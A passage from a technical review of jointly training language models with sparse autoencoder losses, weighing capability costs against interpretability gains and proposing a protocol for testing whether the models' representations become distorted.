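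Leaving the last two layers dense also makes the capability loss look smaller. With all eight layers sparse, the small model's perplexity was 19.40, which is 0.28 nats worse than the dense model. Keeping two layers dense reduced the gap to 0.09 nats, but those layers have no sparse codes to interpret.

Takahashi and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance", or their description of accuracy on other tests as largely on par. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% in the smaller 24-layer model and from 64% to 33% in the larger one. Random guessing would get about 25%. HellaSwag accuracy in the larger model fell from 37% to 28%, also close to chance. Scores were similar mainly on tests such as WinoGrande, where the dense models were barely better than guessing, so accuracy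 could not fall much further.

Some of these accuracies may be wrong, because an appendix lists two models with different perplexities but the same accuracy on all six tests. The perplexities are more informative, and they suggest that the validation loss understates the damage. On WikiText, which differs from the training data, perplexity in the larger 24-layer model rose from 11.73 to 21.98. This is an increase in loss of 0.63 nats, almost three times the increase on text like the training data.

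### ParityTransformer

A learned dictionary at every layer takes a lot of memory and computation, since the model has to store it and compare each activation with all its directions. The ParityTransformer, from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoids most of this by computing its fixed directions when it needs them. Each direction has an index number, and the sign of each coordinate depends on the parity of a particular subset of the index's binary digits, meaning whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. The researchers prove that no two directions overlap much. For activations of 2,048 numbers, the cosine similarity between any two is at most about 0.04.

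The bottleneck is at the input of every feed-forward layer and searches the dictionary in stages. In the two-level version, it first keeps the activation's 16 largest coordinates by magnitude. It then scores only the directions linked to those 16 and keeps the best 32, so the feed-forward layer receives 48 active features out of almost 35,000. Attention layers still read the full residual stream, so a feature that only attention uses can be missing from every code.

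#### The price at equal loss

The researchers trained sparse models, called ParityTransformers, with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and compared them with dense models that reached nearly the same validation loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the dense model reached a loss of 2.828 after 3.0 billion tokens, while the ParityTransformer reached 2.808 after 20 billion. The ParityTransformer therefore used 6.7 times as much data. It also took 1.22 times as long to process each token, so training took about 8 times as long overall.

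For the smaller two-level model, the ratios were 9.4 for data and 1.47 for time per token, which multiply to about 14. The introduction gives "$8-14\times$" as the range for models with 1.3 billion parameters, but the 14 appears to belong to the smaller size. A small model with a third level of features took 2.06 times as long per token as a dense one, so its total training time was about 19 times as long.

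The ratios depend heavily on how the dense model's training ended. Training usually finishes by lowering the learning rate, which reduces the loss quickly. One 1.3-billion-parameter dense model needed 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1% of the target loss because it stopped long before this final phase of its 26-billion-token schedule. Using it as the baseline would have given a data ratio of 2.9. The researchers fairly used the dense model that completed its schedule, which gave a ratio of 6.7. But the small dense baseline stopped at 2.13 billion tokens of a planned 10 billion. It would probably have needed fewer tokens with a completed schedule, so the smaller ParityTransformer may need even more than 14 times as much training.

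These figures compare the compute needed to reach the same loss. The researchers don't report a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens, so their results don't show how much worse the ParityTransformer predicts when both models get the same data. They take the matching losses as a sign that the bottleneck "imposes no obvious ceiling in capabilities". That seems reasonable down to a loss of 2.8, but a ceiling could still appear at the lower losses that larger models reach.

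#### What the auxiliary losses cost

One version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, labelled Aux, has two extra training losses. A reconstruction loss with weight 0.1 penalises the squared difference between the activation and its sparse version. A variance loss with weight 0.05 rewards features whose strength varies a lot across the tokens where they are active. Aux has no sparsity penalty because the bottleneck already fixes the number of active features.

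| Measure | Without extra losses | With both extra losses | Dense, 3.0 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.808 | 2.842 | 2.828 |
| Perplexity on the Pile | 17.65 | 18.56 | 18.23 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 0.385 | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.293 |

This comparison is unusually relevant to joint training because the dictionary is fixed, so the extra losses can only work by changing the model's own weights. The extra losses raised validation loss by 0.034 nats, or 1.2%. Accuracy fell by 15% on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, so the drop is too large to be sampling error in the test, although another training run might give a different result.

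The comparison can't show which of the two losses caused the damage, because no 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained with only one of them. The variance loss has no counterpart in ordinary SAE training. Adding these losses to a dense model could also have a different effect, because the feed-forward layers here already depend on the sparse code.

#### Compared with post-hoc SAEs

The benefits of the ParityTransformer must be weighed against those of a post-hoc SAE, which doesn't affect the model's ordinary predictions. The researchers trained TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the dense model and used SAEBench to compare them with the Aux model's features. Matryoshka SAEs learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

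A classifier that used only a few features to recognise a concept scored 0.802 with the ParityTransformer, 0.786 with the TopK SAE and 0.769 with the Matryoshka SAE. The ParityTransformer also had almost no feature absorption. But its features were harder for a language model to describe, with an automated interpretability score of 0.796, compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for the SAEs. It also did worse than both SAEs on the remaining tests, though SAEBench doesn't recommend those tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

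Steering gave the ParityTransformer a clearer advantage. The researchers strengthened features for 100 simple concepts, such as religion or space, and GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2 how far the resulting text had moved towards the concept. The best average was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE, and the ParityTransformer's text stayed more fluent as steering got stronger. Both averages are low, and the researchers steered the models differently, using several layers for the ParityTransformer and only layer 12 for the dense model, because each worked best that way.

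All these results come from the Aux model, while the estimate of 8 times the training compute comes from the version without extra losses. The Aux model predicts slightly worse than the dense model trained on 3.0 billion tokens, so the features that performed well on probing and steering took somewhat more than 8 times the compute. The improvement in probing over a TopK SAE is small for that much extra compute. The stronger reason to use it is that the feed-forward layers can use only what is in the code, which no post-hoc SAE can guarantee.

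### Weight-sparse transformers

Making the weights sparse has required even more compute. In the sparsest models of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The OpenAI researchers estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable capability.

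Much of this comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its general-purpose units. Non-zero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the processor must either waste its fast units on zeros or use the slower general-purpose ones. Training adds another problem, because any zero weight might become useful later, and the program computes gradients for all of them to find out which.

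Better software would help, and the researchers list several ways to speed up training. But they argue that even specialised chips could not run scattered weights as efficiently as dense ones, because the wiring that takes each weight to the right place uses space that could otherwise be used for arithmetic.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives an idea of how much interpretability weight sparsity adds. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights had a description that held up on new text, compared with about 1% in a dense model of comparable size.

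The ParityTransformer paper uses the OpenAI estimate to present its own design as a practical middle ground. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI models were trained on Python code, with a system designed more for fast experiments than for efficient hardware use. Still, ParityTransformer's factor of 8 to 14 is so far below OpenAI's 100 to 1,000 that the ranking is probably right.

OpenAI's researchers also tried an approach that leaves the dense model unchanged, so it loses no capability, but that requires training a second, weight-sparse model. They train this model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models so that someone can study the sparse one to understand the dense one. Their results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

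### What would a mild joint penalty cost?

These factors don't estimate the effect of joint training, because joint training doesn't force later layers to work from the sparse code alone. Its effect also depends on $\beta$, the weight of the SAE losses. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the jointly trained model approaches the control, whereas a bottleneck with 64 active numbers has no comparable setting.

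There is a mathematical reason to expect small values of $\beta$ to be cheap. Suppose the control model has reached a minimum of its prediction loss. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes how steeply it rises around the minimum, and let $g$ be the gradient of the SAE loss there. For small $\beta$, the joint loss moves the weights by about $-\beta H^{-1} g$. The two losses then change by

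$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\, g^\top H^{-1} g, \qquad \Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} \approx -\beta\, g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

The increase in the model's loss is proportional to the square of $\beta$, while the improvement in the SAE loss is proportional to $\beta$ itself. If some value of $\beta$ raises the model's loss by 0.04 nats, halving $\beta$ should cut that increase to 0.01 nats while keeping half the improvement in the SAE loss.

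Real training doesn't quite meet these conditions. Training usually stops before a language model reaches a minimum, and a penalty present from the first step can lead the model to a different solution instead of moving it slightly away from the old one. Using the formula also means assuming that a lower SAE loss is an improvement, which isn't true when the model lowers it by shrinking its activations.

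A small average decline in performance can also hide a large loss in one ability, as the fall in the ParityTransformer's LAMBADA accuracy showed. Chen and colleagues' benchmark scores were mostly unchanged, but they adapted their models without reconstruction or sparsity losses, so the scores don't establish how joint training affects capability. The direct evidence on that is still Lai and Heimersheim's comparison in a small Shakespeare model.

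Lowering $\beta$ doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the SAEs. A speed test in the ParityTransformer experiments gives an idea of how much this could slow training. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with an ordinary TopK dictionary at each of its 24 layers. The dictionaries increased the total to 4.5 billion parameters, and training ran at 81,000 tokens per second instead of 255,000. SAEs of that size trained beside the model would need much the same computation, so joint training could take about three times as long even if the model's predictions were no worse. Using fewer or smaller SAEs would reduce this. Unlike a sparse bottleneck, the SAEs can be removed after training, so the model runs at its normal speed.

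## Does a better score mean the model is easier to understand?

Researchers can't directly put understanding into a loss function, so they train SAEs for low reconstruction error and sparsity and hope that this produces clear latents. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Post-hoc training already has this problem, but joint training lets the model, and not only the SAE, adapt to the target. A better score from a fresh SAE trained afterwards doesn't establish that the model is easier to understand, because that SAE normally uses the same kinds of loss that the model has already adapted to.

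### Is it right to optimise for performance explained?

Braun and colleagues raised the Goodhart objection against their own end-to-end SAEs, which they trained to preserve the model's outputs. They replied that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

This is a reasonable defence when the model is frozen, because the SAE can only improve its score by matching fixed outputs more closely. Braun and colleagues also checked whether the latents had become harder to interpret. They used automated interpretability scores for about 200 latents per SAE to compare ordinary SAEs with ones trained on both outputs and downstream activations, at similar loss gaps. Latents from the second group scored higher at two of the three layers tested in GPT-2 small, with no significant difference at the third.

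The defence doesn't cover squared error or a sparsity penalty, the losses that Lai and Heimersheim used in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*. Braun and colleagues consider squared error the wrong goal, because a feature can contribute a lot to it while hardly affecting the model's output.

Even a loss based on performance explained would be a poor guide once the model can change. Suppose a model learns to ignore its input and predict letters according to their overall frequency. Its activation never varies, so an SAE can store it in a bias and use no latents. L0 and the loss gap are both zero, and the SAE explains all of the model's performance, because there is so little to explain. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes a similar point about designing interpretable networks, noting that anyone could replace a network with a linear regression, which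 is easy to interpret but predicts very badly.

Comparing models with the same prediction loss rules out this extreme case, and Braun and colleagues' reply then partly holds. Other things being equal, an SAE that accounts for more of the jointly trained model's behaviour is better for someone who will deploy that model. But an SAE can account for behaviour without making it easier for a person to understand.

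### Lookup tables and merged concepts

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still give no insight into the model. It would have one latent for every possible activation, so it wouldn't break activations down into parts they share.

A small example has three features, each present on half of all tokens independently of the others. A dictionary with one latent per feature has an L0 of 1.5. A lookup table with one latent for each combination of features needs seven latents, but its L0 is only 0.875 because at most one is active on any token. Both reconstruct perfectly, so the lookup table has the better L0, even though a reader has to learn seven meanings instead of three.

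For a frozen model, the size of the dictionary limits this trick, since 20 such features have more than a million combinations. A jointly trained model could get around the limit by producing fewer combinations. If it stopped representing the third feature when the first is absent, five latents would be enough for the table above. The prediction loss would prevent this only if the missing combinations mattered for prediction.

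Real SAEs do something similar on a smaller scale. *A Is for Absorption* cites work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained one SAE on the dictionary directions of another. The new SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Using one latent instead of those three lowers L0 by two at every mention of Einstein, but someone who uses a "physicist" latent to find every physicist in a text may miss him.

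Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a lower L0 encourages this kind of merging by forcing several concepts into each active latent. Two of their tests of whether an SAE keeps concepts separate gave the best results at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range of 20 to 200.

Joint training could make merged latents harder to detect. The second SAE can split "Einstein" because the latent's direction is roughly a sum of directions that the dictionary uses elsewhere. A model trained jointly for sparsity might instead learn a new direction for Einstein, unrelated to the one for physicists, which the second SAE could not split. The "Einstein" latent would describe that model accurately, but later layers would have to learn separately how to treat Einstein and how to treat other physicists. A full explanation of the model would therefore be longer, even though L0 would be lower.

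### Latents with holes in them

Feature absorption can happen when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with a separate latent for each feature needs two active latents to represent it. An SAE can keep the reconstruction perfect with only one active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent off for that word.

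*A Is for Absorption* demonstrates this with four artificial features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When they occur independently, the SAE finds all four. When the second feature occurs only with the first, the SAE learns a combined latent for the pair, and the first feature's own latent does not fire on those inputs. These frequencies imply that L0 falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and that the first feature's latent does not fire on a fifth of the inputs where that feature is present.

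The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. One latent at layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't respond to "short". A separate latent for "short" activates instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent harmed the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first took out the latent's "starts with S" part, removing the rest had no significant effect.

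They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Lowering L0 can therefore make latents less reliable. This matters most to someone who wants to use a latent to detect something such as deceptive behaviour, because the examples where the latent is active would all look right and wouldn't reveal the cases it misses.

### What happened when Anthropic made neurons easier to read

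Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work at Anthropic is an early example of a network that became easier to read in one place while apparently hiding features in another. They changed the feed-forward layers of transformers so that each feature would tend to have its own neuron. Their activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, is

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax gives most of its weight to the largest numbers, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A feature concentrated on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes weak.

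Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. When Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after SoLU, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

To measure readability, the researchers looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of neurons with SoLU, compared with 35% without it. In the 64-layer model the improvement was much smaller, from 33% to 42%, so results from small models may not hold in large ones.

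But the LayerNorm that restored performance may also have brought back the features that are spread across neurons. Suppose one feature gives four neurons the values $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and another gives them $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. SoLU turns these into about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.44, -0.06, 0.44, -0.06)$, so the second feature looks negligible. LayerNorm then turns the second vector back into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and gives both vectors the same length. Anyone who inspects the neurons before the LayerNorm, as the researchers did in their test, sees only small values for a feature that later layers receive at full strength.

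Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting wasn't blind and the evidence is circumstantial, but the researchers took it seriously enough to call SoLU "a double-edged sword for interpretability". They still considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood many more features than before.

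In a later note, they said they had become more pessimistic about their readability test. The test uses only strong activations, but a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is very active and several others when it is less active. They thought the test was especially unreliable once researchers start optimising for strong activations with a clear meaning, an example of Goodhart's law.

SoLU involves no SAE, so this isn't direct evidence about joint training. But an SAE loss on the residual stream also rewards simple activations, usually just before a LayerNorm, so training on it could hide features in the same way.

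### Do other tests agree with L0 and the loss gap?

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by testing the latents directly. Karvonen and colleagues did this for more than 200 SAEs on frozen models and found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs were worse than TopK SAEs at balancing L0 against the loss recovered, but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsity levels. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe. It also worsened absorption in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

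Dictionaries that have learned very little can still do well on these tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three kinds whose training is deliberately restricted. In the first, the dictionary directions are random and never change. In the second, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder is random and fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary.

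The best handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a single latent. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

Each figure comes from the handicapped SAE that did best on that test, and no single one did well on all the tests. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, on Gemma-2-2B.

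| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Full training was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Directions kept "near random" can still move well toward a feature. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, probing fell to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681. Training therefore helps, but these tests measure the benefit poorly.

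In another experiment, the researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The features occurred independently, so recovering them was probably easier than recovering features from a real language model.

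If such a score rises slightly or stays flat after joint training, it is therefore only weak evidence about whether the latents became clearer. Chen and colleagues' interpretability score hardly changed when they adapted a model to its SAE, but a test that gives a near-random dictionary 0.87 might not have detected a modest improvement.

### Readable latents and useful latents

Interpretability scores don't reliably predict usefulness either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five SAE types and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could describe its latents and on how well amplifying those latents steered the model's writing. Another language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

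Kendall's rank coefficient between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30. The coefficient is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both rankings and -1 if every pair is reversed. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was therefore better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The coefficient depended on sparsity. At an L0 of around 50, where Lai and Heimersheim compared their models, it was 0.54. At around 520 it was -0.22, which could easily be chance. Each of these groups has only 15 SAEs. Each also mixes all three language models, so differences between the models may explain some of the pattern.

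Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about half compared with the best earlier selection method, but the link between steering and interpretability disappeared. Someone could still understand a latent that is useless for steering, but anyone who wants joint training to make models easier to control would need to test control directly.

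### One huge direction can hide the errors

Reconstruction scores can also mislead because of massive activations, which are a few enormous numbers that many language models produce on certain tokens, often the first in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, mainly because of these numbers. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. If the direction has a share $w$ of the variance, and the SAE fails to explain a fraction $U_{\text{rest}}$ of everything else, the reported error is only

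$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

Joint training can change $w$, so comparing these scores between models could give the wrong answer. Suppose the main direction has 97% of the variance in a control model and the SAE misses 20% of the rest. The reported error is then 0.6%. If the main direction has 78% of the variance in the jointly trained model and the SAE misses only 10% of the rest, the reported error is 2.2%. The second SAE's reported error is almost four times higher, even though it misses half as large a share of the variance outside the main direction.

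If the training loss divides squared error by total variance, training could also lower the loss just by enlarging activations along the main direction. Subtracting each activation's mean wouldn't prevent this, because the main direction isn't necessarily the one LayerNorm ignores. The loss gap is safer because it depends on how errors affect prediction, not on their share of the variance. Lai and Heimersheim use the loss gap for their main results.

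Delisle and Tan also show that two dictionaries can have almost identical scores and very different latents. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from several random starts and identified the 50 latents whose removal harmed prediction most. On average, only 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. Adding a small L1 penalty raised this to 94.9%, while L0 moved only from 64.0 to 63.5 and the error outside the main direction stayed at about 13.9%. Without the penalty, the most important latents were apparently arbitrary ways of building up the main direction.

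Researchers can correct for this by removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the most dominant directions, this also reduced the SAEs' harm to prediction by up to 44%.

### When the model really does become clearer

Joint training might still make a model easier to understand, as well as improving its score. Training a model only to predict text doesn't favour a tidy internal code over a messy one that predicts equally well, so adding an SAE loss might make the tidy one more likely. Elhage and colleagues found it striking that two networks can produce similar outputs while one has an internal state that is much easier for people to read. The smaller circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models also suggest that training can make a model easier to understand.

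Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the encoder reads each feature along its own direction. When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the first latent's input is 0.6. With a threshold below 0.6, that latent turns on by mistake, which raises L0. A threshold of 0.6 prevents this but makes the latent miss weak cases of the first feature. If joint training makes the two directions orthogonal, the false input drops to zero. The SAE can then use a lower threshold, with fewer active latents and fewer missed cases. With only two features, the encoder could avoid the problem by reading along a different direction, but no direction avoids interference from thousands of overlapping features at once.

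Lai and Heimersheim's results are compatible with this kind of improvement, but also with some merging. They ruled out merging based only on an informal impression from working with the latents.

Other observations could distinguish between the two explanations. Several use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a labelled concept.

| Observation | If the features are cleaner | If the model has gamed the score |
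|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on plentiful data | Close to the control's | Higher, if the model dropped useful features |
| Best latent compared with a probe on the full activation | Misses few cases that the probe finds | Misses many |
| Probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction error | Finds little | Finds concepts that the latents leave out |
| Editing one concept through its latents | Leaves related concepts alone | Changes them too |
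| Weak activations of a latent | Fit its description | Often come from unrelated text |
| Handicapped SAEs trained on both models | Improve less than fully trained ones | Improve just as much |

The probe on the full activation is needed because a latent can be correct to stay off. If a jointly trained model no longer computes the first letter of "short", its "starts with S" latent should not fire on that word. If the probe still detects the S, the latent has missed information that is in the activation. If the probe fails too, the model has probably dropped that information, and the researcher should check whether it has also lost an ability.

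The probe on the reconstruction error tests for the kind of hiding that Elhage and colleagues suspected. It can amplify a faintly stored feature, just as a later layer can. Finding a concept in the error doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researcher would also need to remove that component and check whether the predictions change.

Small models limit what these tests can show. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tests based on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, probably because the smaller model represents ideas such as professions less well. Lai and Heimersheim's model is far smaller than either, and they published only the first comparison in the table, on a dataset that their model easily overfits. But their model reads Shakespeare one character at a time, and some concepts in that text can be labelled exactly, such as vowels,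 capital letters and speakers' names, so researchers could run the probing tests on it with little effort.

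## How can distortion be tested with independent dictionaries?

A dictionary is independent of a jointly trained model if its losses never affected the model's weights. In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim tested their models with independent SAEs only at layers that had an SAE loss during training. A fuller test would vary the layer and the type of SAE, and would add control models to show whether the learned dictionary mattered or whether any pressure towards sparsity would have had the same effect. The protocol below would suit a model about the size of the TinyStories models.

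### Four sets of models

| Set | Losses that train the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Prediction loss | The baseline |
| Stop-gradient | Prediction loss, while an SAE trains alongside | A check on the code, and a fair comparison for the joint SAE |
| Joint | Prediction loss and SAE losses | The method under test |
| Random dictionary | Prediction loss and SAE losses, with random directions that never change | A check on whether the learned directions matter |

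Each set needs several models, say five, with different random seeds. The same seeds should be used in every set, so that models sharing a seed start from the same weights and read the same text in the same order. Each stop-gradient model should then finish identical to its control, so any real difference points to a bug such as shared gradient clipping. The SAE from the stop-gradient run is also the right comparison for the joint SAE, because both learned from activations that kept shifting.

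In the random-dictionary models, training updates the encoder but leaves the dictionary directions fixed. If fresh SAEs improve as much on these models as on the joint ones, the gain comes from general pressure to use few directions rather than from the particular directions the joint SAE learned.

There should be enough training text to train each model without repeating any text, so that reduced overfitting can't explain the results. If the joint models predict worse than the controls, the researcher should also test earlier checkpoints of the controls that have the same prediction loss as the joint models.

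The SAE losses should apply at only some layers, for example after blocks 2, 4 and 6 of an eight-block model. Training fresh SAEs at all eight layers would then show whether activations at the other layers became harder to encode. If the loss gap falls after block 4 but rises after block 5, the model may have moved complexity instead of removing it.

### How many fresh SAEs?

A reasonable standard is a ReLU SAE trained with three seeds. The researcher then changes one thing at a time, training three wider SAEs and three TopK ones. That makes nine SAEs per layer and 72 per model, or 1,080 across 15 models (the stop-gradient ones duplicate the controls). Repeating any of these at several sparsity levels would add more. This is feasible for tiny models, but for larger ones the researcher would have to train fewer SAEs.

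Adding models reduces uncertainty more than adding SAEs to the same model. Suppose the loss gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 between models trained in the same way, and 0.01 between SAEs on one model. Averaging 15 SAEs on a single model leaves an uncertainty of about 0.020, because they all share that model's quirks. Averaging three SAEs on each of five models reduces it to about 0.009.

All the SAEs should get the same amount of training and the same effort in choosing a learning rate. Otherwise a fresh SAE could score badly only because its settings suited the control's activations better.

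### Two SAEs on the same model also disagree

SAEs that start from different random weights learn partly different dictionaries, even from identical activations. A mismatch between a joint dictionary and a fresh one is therefore evidence about joint training only if it is larger than the mismatch between two fresh ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, maximizing their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and higher after longer training.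 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in 5% or fewer. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs with a similar L0 had 81% stable latents and only 0.3% unstable ones, though they explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

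Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found much lower figures, with 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matching between seeds in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted two latents as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter matching rule made almost no difference to their own results. The amount of training data may matter more, since Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion.

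*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* supports this explanation. On a small transformer trained for arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary has stopped changing. Researchers should measure the noise floor with their own SAEs instead of using a published figure.

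Some similarity also arises by chance, especially in small models. In the Shakespeare model's 64 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 512 other random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.37. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match among even 65,000 random directions is only about 0.09. An average similarity of 0.4 would therefore be far above chance in Gemma but barely above it in the Shakespeare model.

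Fresh SAEs on different models need different starting weights, because a shared start can make them agree more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, which probably inflated the agreement that other researchers found between layers. Brzozowski and Chung (*Aligned Training*, 2026) also attribute the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point.

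With these precautions, the simplest overlap test needs only the joint model, not the control. If two fresh SAEs share 40% of their latents, and the joint SAE shares 38% with each of them, the joint dictionary is not unusual. If it shares only 10%, it describes the activations in a different way that ordinary training rarely reaches.

#### Different latents in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of the activation even when their latents don't match. For example, one SAE might cover a plane in activation space with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another covers it with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction's nearest counterpart is 60 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

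Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents' directions filled fewer dimensions than the stable ones'. Their effective rank was about 59% to 65% of the activation's number of dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents also approximated well the space covered by another SAE's unstable latents. In a 32-dimensional simulation, the researchers spread 80 features over the whole space and confined 20 to a plane. SAEs almost always recovered the 80, but each latent for the other 20 had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

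The protocol should compare subspaces as well as single latents. If the joint SAE's unmatched latents lie in the subspace spanned by the fresh SAEs' unmatched latents, the dictionaries probably differ only in the directions they use to represent that subspace. If they lie outside it, the joint SAE may have captured something that the fresh SAEs miss.

Unmatched latents may also matter little for prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, had earlier found that features learned by several SAEs are more likely to correspond to features of the input. The researcher should report how much of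 the prediction depends on the shared latents, as well as how many there are.

### Scoring every dictionary on every model

In a cross-application table, each row is a dictionary, each column is a model, and each cell gives the loss gap when that dictionary is inserted into that model. By default, the table would mostly reflect the different coordinates that separately trained models use. Two control models could have the same features in different directions, so an SAE from one would fail on the other even though neither model is distorted. Starting both models from the same weights helps, but they can still diverge during training.

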